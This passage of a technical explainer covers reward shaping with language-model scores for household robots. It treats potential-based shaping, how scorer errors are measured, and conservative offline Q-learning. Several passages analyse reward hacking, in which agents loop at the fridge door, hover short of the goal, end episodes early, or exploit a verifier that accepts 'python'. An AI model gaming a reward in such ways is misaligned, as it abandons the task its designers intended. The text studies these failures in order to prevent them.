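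There is a version of the theorem for actions, called potential-based advice. The potential becomes $\Phi(s,a)$, and the shaping reward compares the action with the next one:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is the score of the first action, which the robot does choose. The shaped value is now $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so each action loses a different amount. Suppose that "open fridge" scores 2 and "find sofa" scores −1. Their shaped values are 0.980 − 2 = −1.020 and 0.961 + 1 = 1.961, and a robot that picks the higher one walks off to the sofa. To correct this, the robot has to add the score back when it chooses:

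$$a = \arg\max_a \left[Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\right]$$

At the start of training, when all learned values are 0, this rule picks the action with the highest score. As the values become more accurate, they correct for wrong scores, which eventually make no difference.

A second variant takes the current action's score and subtracts the previous action's score divided by $\gamma$. The previous score is already fixed when the robot chooses an action, so nothing needs to be added back. But the designer must cancel the last action's score when the episode ends.

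A disadvantage of the first variant is that adding the scores back requires a score for every available action at every decision, even after training. The household robot must therefore keep running the language model, or a small network that imitates its scores, and avoiding this was one of the main reasons for scoring the recordings in advance.

A more ambitious method learns a potential whose changes reproduce any advice the designer chooses. The robot then receives the advice itself as its reward, and this is meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) found a flaw in the method, which its inventors had believed kept that guarantee. The paper's own algorithm also accepts arbitrary advice, and in experiments it reached the optimal policy even when the advice was misleading.

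### A scale with zero at the top

Ng and colleagues' theorem accepts any potential, but some are more useful than others. An ideal choice is $V^*(s)$, the value of the best action in each state. The expected shaped reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 0$$

Researchers call this difference the advantage of the action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one. At the wall shelf, for example, $V^*$ is 0.961 and the best action is to grab the cereal, which gets 0. An impossible action that wastes one step gets 0.951 − 0.961 = −0.010, and a trip to the sofa gets about −0.019. The advantage is probably the closest measure of how useful an action is, since usefulness depends on what else the robot could do.

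On such a scale, no action earns a positive reward, so the robot can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop of actions. Knox and colleagues proved that if the highest available reward is 0 in every state, then for any discount factor the robot can act optimally by taking the action with the highest immediate reward, without looking ahead.

A designer can move Lee and colleagues' scale in this direction by subtracting 2 from every score. Finding the shelf, grabbing the cereal, finding the fridge and each opening of the door then earn 0. Each closing of the door with the cereal still in hand earns −2, −3 or −4, so the loop at the fridge totals −36, −54 or −72. Finishing the task earns 1.

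This works only if the scorer gives the right action the top score. Suppose it copies the fault in the cereal demonstration and gives "find fridge" −1 while the robot is holding the cereal, but gives 2 to finding the wall shelf again. After the subtraction, finishing the task earns −3 + 1 = −2, and finding the shelf over and over earns 0. The subtraction isn't potential-based, so the theorem doesn't protect against such mistakes.

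Rewards that are never positive also create the opposite danger, that the robot may learn to end the episode early. ALFRED has an action for stopping. If an overly strict scorer gives each of six correct steps a 1, the robot gets −6 for them after the subtraction, plus 1 for success, for a total of −5. If stopping immediately scores −2, its reward after the subtraction is −4, so the robot gets a higher reward for stopping than for doing the task. Müller and Kudenko describe the same tendency in tasks with a constant reward per step, where an agent may concentrate on reaching any final state it has found, whether or not it is the goal.

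An incentive to end the episode early does no harm if episodes end only through success or the time limit, because the robot can then end one early only by finishing the task. If episodes can end in other ways, the designer could subtract the highest score in each situation instead of a fixed 2, so that the best available action always gets 0. But this requires scoring every available action, not only the one the robot took.

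### A progress score as the potential

It is simpler to ask the language model to score the situation directly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) does this. A language model splits the task into subgoals, and a second prompt asks it to score from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The potential is this score times a positive constant $c$. The paper's central proposition is that any bounded potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. Bad scores could still slow down learning.

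This strong guarantee is false as written, because both conditions from the theory above can fail. It is true with two corrections.

The first problem is that real episodes end, while the proof takes the number of steps to infinity so that $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. The paper's three-state example shows the problem. The agent can go forward from the start to the middle, then from the middle to the end, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode stops. It can also stay, which gives a reward of $-0.1$ and puts it back at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to go forward twice, for a return of 0.9.

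If the final state now has a potential of −10 and the others have 0, going forward twice has a return of $0.9 \times (1 - 9) = -7.2$. Waiting at the start forever has a much higher return of $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$, and walking to the middle and back forever has a return of −0.47, which is higher still. The best policy is therefore never to finish, even though the potential is bounded.

Hounwanou and colleagues tested four potentials on this example, and the best policy remained the best under all four. But one of their results shows the leftover term. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy should fall from 0.9 to −0.1 if only the starting potential mattered, but they report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is $\gamma^2 \times 1$, the final potential discounted over two steps.

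Their prompt can't produce a score of −10, but the leftover can also do harm when scores are in the normal range. Suppose that $c = 2$ and that the model gives a score of 1 to some unfinished situation in the cereal task, but gives the final state a 0 because the cereal is out of sight once the robot closes the fridge. Finishing has a return of 0.951, while waiting in the overrated situation until step 40 has a higher return of $2 \times 0.99^{40} \approx 1.34$. Grześ recommends fixing this by setting the potential to 0 wherever the episode stops.

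The second problem arises when the agent moves on to a new subgoal $g$. The shaping reward in the paper is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

The software uses the old subgoal to score the states before and after an action, even if the robot has just completed that subgoal. When the robot opens the fridge, the new state scores 1 for the subgoal "open the fridge". One step later, the software scores that same state for the next subgoal, "put the cereal in the fridge", and subtracts the result. If that score is 0.1, the two scores don't cancel, and the robot keeps a reward of about 0.9.

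With $c = 1$, each such switch can earn nearly as much reward as completing the whole task. The software also replans from time to time. If the robot closes the fridge and the new plan begins with "open the fridge", the robot can collect the bonus again, which brings back the loop at the fridge door. The robot is also rewarded for unnecessary subgoals, and language models write many of them. When Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters, plan 20 tasks in a simple grid world, its plans contained 8.0 subgoals on average, compared with about 3.6 in the reference plans. On average, 5.3 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the reference.

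To repair this, the software should score the new state for the new subgoal $g'$, so that the same number comes off at the next step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$$

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) expresses the same idea by treating the position in the plan as part of the state and using one fixed potential over the combined state.

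With this formula alone, the robot would be penalized for completing a subgoal, because the potential drops from 1 to 0.1. The optimal policy would not change, but the penalty would be a confusing signal for the learner. Counting the completed subgoals in the potential removes the drop. For example, the potential could be the number of completed subgoals plus the score for the current one, divided by the length of the plan. Ng and colleagues used a similar approach in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal. They made the collected flags part of the state, and their potential estimated the remaining distance from the number of subgoals left.

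There is no evidence yet on whether the progress scores help. Hounwanou and colleagues set $c$ to 0 in their only training experiment, because running the language model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Their agent still received the subgoals and succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, over three runs each. But the software never recognised any subgoal as complete, because phrases like "turn left to face the wall" didn't match the events it checked for, so the comparison isn't a useful test of the subgoals either.

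### Progress functions written as code

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, combined a potential with reward code and did train robots on the resulting reward. In their method, PRM4RL, GPT-4o writes a program before training starts. One part of the program lists the subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". A second part works out from the state which subtask the robot is on, and a third calculates progress on that subtask. Total progress is the number of completed subtasks plus a value from 0 to 1 for the current one, which avoids the drop described above. The reward is the potential-based change in total progress, plus a bonus for success. The robot's policy also receives a description of the current subtask.

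Like other reward code, the program always gives the same number for the same state, as the theorem requires. But it needs exact measurements that a list of visible objects doesn't provide.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks for simulated robot arms, such as closing a drawer, opening a window and lifting a cube. Ten tasks came from the Meta-World benchmark and five from ManiSkill, with five training runs each. They compared the method with ELLM, in which a language model generates subtasks and the robot earns a reward for completing them. They also compared it with Text2Reward, whose reward code doesn't divide the task into stages, and with the dense reward that experts had written for each benchmark task.

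PRM4RL learned faster and succeeded more often on nearly all the tasks. The difference was largest for picking an object out of a hole and for setting a peg upright, where the comparison methods stayed below 15% and PRM4RL reached nearly 100%. Without the subtask descriptions, the robot learned more slowly but still did better than with Text2Reward. When the researchers kept the descriptions but replaced the progress reward with the experts' reward, performance fell considerably.

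In the experiment most relevant to a household robot, the researchers used the progress value itself as the reward at every step, instead of the change in progress. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising, as the arithmetic in the fridge door example predicts. A robot that hovers just short of the goal with a progress of 2.9 receives a reward of 2.9 at every step, so it has an incentive to stay there. Both versions used the same progress judgements from the language model and differed only in how the researchers turned them into a reward.

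The paper's example program also shows why a guarantee that tolerates errors is useful. In the task of picking up an object and moving it to a goal, the total progress approaches 3 as the object nears the goal. When the object arrives, the program moves on to the last subtask and returns 1 instead of a number above 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping reward is then about 0.99 − 3 = −2.01, so the robot is penalized for succeeding unless the bonus is larger than the penalty.

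An earlier line in the same program contains a worse mistake. It divides the remaining distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved so far, when it should divide by the initial distance. If the robot has lifted the object by 1 centimetre and the goal is still 20 centimetres away, the progress on this subtask is 1 − 20/1 = −19. Used as a direct reward, this would strongly discourage the robot from lifting anything. Used as a potential, it cancels in the sum, so lifting the object remains the best choice. The programs that Zhang and colleagues used in training may have been better than the printed one.

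Their reward formula doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. This hardly matters in their setting, because a progress of 3 at the end of a 500-step episode adds only $3 \times 0.99^{500} \approx 0.02$ to the discounted return. After 40 steps it would add about 2, so setting the potential to 0 is more important for household tasks with high-level actions, where episodes are short.

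### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only to the task reward the designer supplies. If the success check accepts cereal on top of the fridge, leaving it there stays optimal with or without shaping. Without any task reward, every policy has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the robot has nothing to learn.

This is a serious restriction for offline learning, because perhaps only about 50 of Lee and colleagues' 8,000 recordings had a success flag. With a potential, the learner could not have determined which of the other recordings were worth imitating, whereas raw scores still favour some actions over others. In a simulator, the designer can avoid the problem by checking the goal conditions of every recording, but in a real home a person has to check the result, for example by looking in the fridge. Raw scores can replace a missing task reward but may teach the wrong behaviour,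 while a potential avoids that risk but can't replace the reward.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial action values have the potential added. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the action values, and its usefulness depends on how good that guess is, whether the potential comes from progress scores, code or a ranking of situations. A bad guess can keep the robot away from the goal for a very long time, even though reaching the goal is still optimal.

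Even a perfect guess at the optimal values $V^*$ can fail to help if the agent's own value estimates start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko used $V^*$ as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid, where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. With starting values of 0, the agent learned quickly but its performance took a while to settle, and starting values of 0.01 removed this delay. With starting values of 1 or −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. An agent whose starting values are too high has to try every action before it can recognise the good ones, while one whose values are too low gets stuck on whichever poor action it tried first.

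The size of the potential matters for a similar reason. If the potential in the cereal task ran from 0 to 5 instead of from 0 to 5/6, closing the fridge at the end would earn −5 + 1 = −4. It would still be the best action, but for a learner that starts with values of 0, the first success would be a large loss. For this case, Müller and Kudenko derive the rule that the potential should stay between 0 and the reward for success.

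Small amounts of progress can also earn a negative reward, because the reward discounts the new potential before subtracting the old one. The reward is positive only if the robot's progress in one step exceeds $\Phi(s)(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.5, this is about 0.005, which a high-level action easily exceeds. Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.8$ with one of their two learning algorithms. At a total progress of 3, the robot would then need to advance by more than 0.75 of a subtask in a single step to earn a positive reward. Their robots still learned, so these negative rewards do not necessarily prevent learning.

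A designer can counter them by shifting the potential. Lowering it by 1 everywhere except at the end adds 0.01 to the reward for each ordinary step when $\gamma = 0.99$. But it also adds 1 to the reward for the step that ends the episode, even when the robot fails. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the shift less suitable for short episodes, and the household tasks have short episodes of at most 40 steps.

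## Measuring how often the scores are wrong

Bad scores can slow learning down or teach the robot the wrong behaviour, and scoring a full dataset takes thousands of queries. It is therefore worth having people check a few hundred scores before training starts.

### A check before training

The steps for the check should come from the behaviour the scorer will judge. Expert demonstrations are a poor choice because every step in them is right, so a scorer that gave every step a 2 would look perfect. For offline learning, the designer can draw steps at random from the recordings. For online learning, the designer can run the untrained policy for a while and draw steps from that run.

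Two people then label each step with the scorer's rubric, without seeing its scores. Using a single labeller is risky because people disagree. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers test programs for robots, cites a case in which three people accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of 30 computer-generated tasks.

The labellers should have information that the scorer's prompt lacks, such as whether the fridge door is open. If the scorer approves "put cereal in fridge" while the door is shut, it may have misjudged the action, or the prompt may have left out the state of the door. A second label, based only on what the prompt contains, shows which of these happened. Rewording the rubric can help only if the scorer misjudged the action.

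A simulator can label impossible actions by trying them, but its own checks need testing too. Li and colleagues report that an audit of seven simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs. One success check counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table.

The results go into a confusion table, which compares the scorer's answers with the labels. Here is an invented example with 1,000 steps, in which a score of 1 or 2 counts as flagging the step as useful:

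| Label | Steps | Flagged as useful | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Impossible | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Useless | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Harmful | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The scorer wrongly approves 95 of the 950 steps that aren't useful, or 10%. However, it approves 40% of the harmful steps, which is a serious weakness. The separate rows also suggest different fixes. A program that checks preconditions would remove the 60 errors on impossible actions, while the errors on harmful actions may mean that the rubric has no level for harm.

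With only 50 harmful steps, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The designer can find and label more harmful steps, as long as they don't distort the overall totals. As an example of what can go wrong with a small sample, Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that built its own success detector while practising robot tasks in simulation and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector later classified 699 attempts as successful, and 91% of those classifications were wrong.

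### When useful steps are rare

In the invented example, the scorer flags 140 steps as useful, and only 45 of them are. Its precision, the share of flagged steps that really are useful, is 32%. This may be surprising, since the scorer is right about 90% of the useful steps and 90% of the rest. But the rest are 19 times as numerous, so a tenth of them outnumbers nearly all of the useful ones. If $p$ is the share of useful steps, $r$ the share of those that the scorer flags, and $f$ the share of other steps that it flags, then

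$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

On a balanced test set with 500 useful steps and 500 others, the same scorer would flag 450 of the useful steps and 50 of the others, for a precision of 90%. Its accuracy is 90% on both sets, so accuracy doesn't show the difference in precision. A scorer that called every step useless would be 95% accurate on the original sample. To reach 90% precision on that sample, the scorer could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 useless steps, or about 0.5%.

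A share as low as 5% is realistic for an untrained robot. In the cereal demonstration, only one of the 58 actions at the wall shelf gets a 2. The share rises as the robot learns, and precision rises with it if the error rates stay the same.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, calculated the same effect for language models that check a simulated customer-support agent's work for faults. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, which gives a precision of 85%. If only 5% of the runs were faulty, its precision would be 9%. The same model flagged none of the clean runs when it received every step and instructions to check each one. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which would put its precision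 at 55% if 5% of the runs were faulty.

An 8-billion-parameter judge found 99% of the faults, but it also flagged every clean run. Mohammadi exposed this kind of failure by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it was made from. A designer can do the same for a household robot by taking a recorded step, changing one fact in the prompt, and scoring both versions. For example, "close fridge" should score well when the cereal is in the fridge and badly when the robot is still holding it. If the two scores are the same, the scorer isn't using that fact.

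### Recognising a completed subgoal

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) compared seven open language models with a human labeller in MiniHack, a game that can represent its scenes as text. The agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal in a second room. The researchers collected 256 single steps from an agent acting at random and balanced them so that picking up the key, unlocking the door and doing neither were about equally common. The labeller found that 171 steps achieved a subgoal and 85 did not.

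The models received the situation before and after each step and decided whether the step achieved a subgoal. In half of the tests the prompt named the two subgoals, and in the other half each model invented its own. The observation was either the whole game screen or a 9-by-9 crop around the agent. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of achieved subgoals that the model found (1 is perfect). Parentheses show the number of false positives, out of a possible 85.

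| Model | Screen, given | Crop, given | Screen, invented | Crop, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 (38) | 0.78 (37) | 0.74 (52) | 0.72 (53) |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.73 (10) | 0.76 (33) | 0.77 (60) | 0.81 (68) |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.66 (3) | 0.63 (29) | 0.82 (66) | 0.83 (52) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.64 (4) | 0.61 (7) | 0.80 (59) | 0.45 (47) |
| Command R | 0.60 (21) | 0.75 (28) | 0.56 (33) | 0.60 (44) |
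| Mistral 7B | 0.48 (2) | 0.61 (3) | 0.57 (53) | 0.65 (57) |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.00 (0) | 0.76 (42) | 0.00 (0) | 0.47 (7) |

Two-thirds of the steps were positive, so answering "yes" at every step would give an F1 score of 0.80. Only three of the 28 results are higher. The results are therefore weaker than they look, although Pignatelli and colleagues consider them promising.

F1 can also give the worse reward a higher score. Given the whole screen and the subgoals, Llama-3 70B missed half of the achieved subgoals but made only 3 false positives. When it generated the subgoals itself, it missed almost none but wrongly approved 66 of the 85 steps that achieved no subgoal, and its F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.82. If only 5% of steps achieved a subgoal, its precision would be about 43% with given subgoals and 6% with generated ones. When the subgoals were given, cropping the screen also raised F1 for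 five models but increased false positives for six.

Some of the false positives may be reasonable when the models invented their own subgoals, since they often added goals like walking to an object, which the labeller did not count. The models are also small or old, and Pignatelli and colleagues did not train an agent on their answers.

### Ranking situations instead of scoring them

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, trained agents using language models that ranked two consecutive situations by which was closer to the goal. They tested three grid worlds, in which the agent had to reach a target with zero, one or two locked doors in the way, and checked 1,000 rankings per world against the correct ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

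| Locked doors | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Two | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Lin and colleagues then trained a small network to give each situation a score $\sigma$ that fits the rankings. Suppose that the model ranks situation $a$ above situation $b$ in a share $c$ of its answers. The loss for this pair is

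$$\mathcal{L} = -c \ln q - (1-c)\ln(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sigma_a - \sigma_b)}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of ranking $a$ first that the two scores imply. The loss is lowest when $q = c$, which means that

$$\sigma_a - \sigma_b = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

If the model contradicts itself half of the time, $c = 0.5$ and the two scores are equal. If it prefers $a$ in 80% of its answers, the difference is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The agent's reward is the score of the new situation minus the score of the old one, so a comparison about which the model is unsure earns almost nothing. (In practice the network has to fit many pairs at once, so the differences are only approximate.)

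With one ranking per pair, using these differences as the reward usually worked better in the grid worlds than using the score itself. Agents also learned fastest from the differences when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B did the ranking. But with rankings from a weaker model, Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, agents failed in both worlds with locked doors under every method of calculating the reward.

When the rankings came from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, the differences did worse than the direct scores in Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. Lin and colleagues blame the prompt, which told the models to compare the robot's speed in the two situations. They suspect that the weaker models rewarded going faster instead of simply moving forward.

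Asking Mixtral to rank each pair five times improved training, especially in the world with one door. In a simulated test, the researchers added random errors to correct rankings until only 60% were right. With ten rankings per pair, the agent still came close to the best possible return. Random errors partly cancel because, on average, six of the ten rankings are correct.

Real errors often don't cancel. If a model ranks "cereal on top of the fridge" above "cereal in hand, fridge open" in nine out of ten answers, the network learns a difference of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in the wrong direction. The formula measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

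The shaping theorem doesn't help here either. It guarantees that shaping won't change which behavior is best under the task reward, but Lin and colleagues used no task reward, only penalties such as a fixed penalty per step. If we ignore those penalties and the discount, the agent gets the most reward by finishing in the situation with the highest score, even if it is the wrong one.

### Which errors do more harm

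A designer can make a scorer stricter, for example by rewarding only scores of 2. This reduces false positives but causes more false negatives, which are useful steps that earn nothing. Several experiments suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile. In a robot-learning experiment from *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), rewarding some failures by mistake damaged learning much more than withholding some earned rewards. Part of the reason may be that false positives can outnumber false negatives. In the example with 1,000 steps, an error rate of 10% produces 95 false positives and only 5 false negatives.

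*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in three games with very rare rewards. Agents were rewarded when a vision-language model judged their behaviour similar to an instruction. Agents trained with two versions of this reward scored 41% and 49% lower than agents that received a bonus for exploring. Agents with neither the bonus nor the model's reward scored only 28% lower, so adding the model's reward lowered scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

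To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues made two versions of a correct reward. They removed some of the rewards in the first and added small, one-off rewards at wrong places in the second. The added rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the same percentage meant a share of the rewarded places in the first version and a share of the whole map in the second. They argue from theory that a false positive makes a situation look closer to the goal than it is, which raises an upper limit on how far the policy can fall short, but a higher limit doesn't prove that the policy will be worse. They acknowledge that their test games, where rewards are rare, may exaggerate the harm.

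The evidence from training language models is more mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code and added errors to its reward. With 5% false positives and 50% false negatives, the best average test result was 0.896. With the rates swapped it was 0.878, and with both at 50%, which makes the reward random, it was 0.781. The first two results are close, and nearly every result comes from a single run. Swapping the rates also changes the verifier's accuracy unless exactly half of the programs are correct, so the paper draws no general conclusion about which error is worse.

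Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in rewards for language models. They conclude that it matters less how often a reward is wrong than whether its errors follow a pattern. If the errors are random, the policy usually still learns but needs longer, while false positives that it can learn to trigger may ruin training. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a model trained on a correct reward solved 85.6% of the problems. When the reward also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model solved 0.6%. A similar error that occurred only half the time did not cause this drop.

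A precision of 32% is more worrying if the scorer repeats the same errors than if its errors are random. With random errors, a useful action receives a reward 90% of the time and any other action 10% of the time, so a learner that tries each action often enough can easily distinguish the two. But if the scorer always rewards the same tenth of the useless actions, those actions receive as much reward as the useful ones, and the policy will learn to take them. The designer should therefore score some of the false positives several times and group them by action and situation. If most of the 95 come from a handful of actions, such as "grab creamy buns", they are dangerous even though the overall false-positive rate is modest.

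### Confidence and thresholds

A scorer is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The confidence can come from token probabilities, from the agreement among repeated answers, or from a number that the model states, which is often too high. To test calibration, the designer groups the labelled steps by confidence and counts the correct answers in each group. If 200 answers have a confidence of about 80% and only 130 of them are right, the accuracy is 65% and the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

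$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

A scorer can be well calibrated on a test set without being useful. The 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's test flagged almost everything, yet its calibration error was lower than that of the judge that read only the final reply (0.148 compared with 0.253). It was usually right because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, it would be right about 5% of the time with the same stated confidence. Calibration, like precision, therefore has to be tested on steps from the robot's real behaviour.

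Robot researchers have used labelled examples to decide when a language model is confident enough for a robot to act without asking a person. In KnowNo, a system from 2023, a language model chose among several possible next actions. The system used the examples to set a confidence threshold and discarded any option that fell below it. If more than one option remained, the robot asked a person.

Huang and colleagues applied a related method to rewards. They took examples of correctly followed instructions and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, would pass. They also lowered the reward for instructions that the model recognised suspiciously often. Together, the two changes improved the agents' scores by an average of 67% with one reward model and 22% with the other.

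This threshold's guarantee covers only the correct examples, so it doesn't limit how many useless steps also pass. A designer who is more worried about false positives can set the threshold on useless steps instead, so that only 0.5% of them pass. But with 950 labelled useless steps, that threshold depends on about five examples, so it needs checking on a fresh sample.

### How current models do as judges

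Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had language models look for unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps in household tasks, which is close to what a scorer does. People had carried out the tasks in a simulator and made mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. In a single pass, o4-mini found 80% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Scout each found 74%, and DeepSeek-R1 found 68%. Between 85% and 100% of the errors the models reported were real. A half-trained robot makes cruder mistakes than a person does, so its errors may be easier to catch, but it will make many more of them.

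Most other recent tests use video. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 detectors on a benchmark called FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. In studies that say which kind of error occurred, the judges usually err by calling failures successes. One evaluator was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all its errors were false positives. Another judged 61 of 101 failed runs to be successes.

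Here too, a good average can hide poor performance on one kind of failure. Li and colleagues cite a reward model that scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time. When the robot had failed by handling the wrong object, this dropped to 37%, which is worse than guessing. They also describe judges that were shown a robot losing progress, along with a false statement that it was making progress. The false statement turned correct judgements into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than a neutral line of text did. A warning that the text might be wrong removed most of the effect, and the same warning could be useful next to a list of completed actions.

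*RoboReward* (Lee and colleagues) found that reward models that were more accurate on recorded episodes tended to produce more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. But accuracy varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's ratings on the five-level scale were off by 0.28 levels on one set of robot videos and by 1.37 on another. The effect on training can also vary widely between tasks. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used progress scores from Qwen3-VL to weight a robot's training examples. The success rate rose from 8% to 95% for pulling a tissue out of a box but fell from 47% to 18% for opening a drawer. A designer should therefore check each kind of task separately.

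The newest models are better. Memmel and colleagues, whose method has the model describe the video before scoring it, tested how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance, Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.734 and GPT-6 Astra 0.714. Ignoring ties, about 86% of the pairs were in the right order. However, the test covers whole attempts, which is a different problem from deciding whether one household action helps.

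The check also needs repeating during training, because the robot's remaining failures change as it improves. Li and colleagues describe a simulated task in which researchers raised a controller's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some of its failures left the object hovering in the air. A vision-language judge counted 31.1% of these as successes before the improvement and 50.0% afterwards, because a larger share of the remaining ones were below the rim of a tray, where the judge usually got them wrong. Labelling a few dozen new failures at each stage of training would reveal such a change.

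## Training a policy on the scores

Researchers have trained policies on a language model's scores in three ways. They have scored recorded episodes once and trained offline, queried the language model while the robot practised, or trained a separate reward model to predict the language model's scores. The choice affects how many queries a project needs and what happens when the robot encounters a situation the language model hasn't scored.

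### Scoring the recordings once

In the offline arrangement, the designer collects recordings, has the scorer rate each recorded action, saves the reward with the action, and runs the learning algorithm on the finished dataset. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 58 outputs this way. Each output estimates the value of one action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate.

However, to work out an action's value, the learner needs both the score and the observation that followed, and the recordings contain that observation only for actions the robot took. Scoring all 58 actions at every step, as CoREN's sequence check requires, doesn't supply the missing observations. Impossible actions are an exception because they leave the house as it was. A designer with a program that checks preconditions could add them to the dataset with almost no extra work, using the old observation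 as the new one.

The 8,000 recordings come to 320 per task. A six-step task has 6 × 58 = 348 combinations of step and action, so the recordings may well include a large share of the possible single mistakes. They can include only a small share of the possible cases of two mistakes in a row, because the robot can choose two consecutive actions in 58² = 3,364 ways from any one situation.

### Why untried actions look too good

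Most value-learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, so each estimate depends on the value of the best next action, meaning the one with the highest of the network's 58 estimates. Some of those estimates are guesses, because no recording contains the action in that situation. Some guesses are too high, and taking the maximum favors them.

Suppose the robot is in front of the closed fridge with the cereal in its hand, and the recordings contain only two actions there, "open fridge" (with a true value of 0.980) and "find sofa" (0.961). If the network estimates 1.5 for the untried action "sit on sofa", the robot will try to sit down. The error also spreads to the previous action, "find fridge", whose estimate becomes 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485 instead of 0.970. In online learning, the robot would try to sit, nothing would happen, and the estimate would fall, but an offline learner can't try the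 action, so its estimate never gets corrected this way.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty that holds such guesses down. Lee and colleagues used this method for all their offline robots. In its most common form, the learner minimises the following quantity, averaged over the recorded steps:

$$\beta\left[\ln\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left(Q(s,a_{\text{rec}}) - y\right)^2$$

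Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action, $y$ is the usual estimate of its value from the reward and the next situation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates most. Subtracting $Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})$ raises the recorded action's estimate back up.

The penalty pushes each action's estimate down with a strength of $\beta$ times the action's share of the sum of exponentials minus its share of the recordings, and a negative result pushes the estimate up. If we ignore the other 55 actions, the estimates 0.98, 0.96 and 1.5 give shares of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46. If the recordings contain "open fridge" and "find sofa" equally often, the penalty pushes the estimate for "sit on sofa" down with a strength of $0.46\beta$ and each of the others up with about $0.23\beta$. The squared term then pulls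 the estimates for the two recorded actions back towards $y$, but nothing raises the estimate for the untried action again.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty keeps the estimated value of the policy as a whole below its true value, although estimates for single actions can still be too high. On many benchmarks, their policies achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

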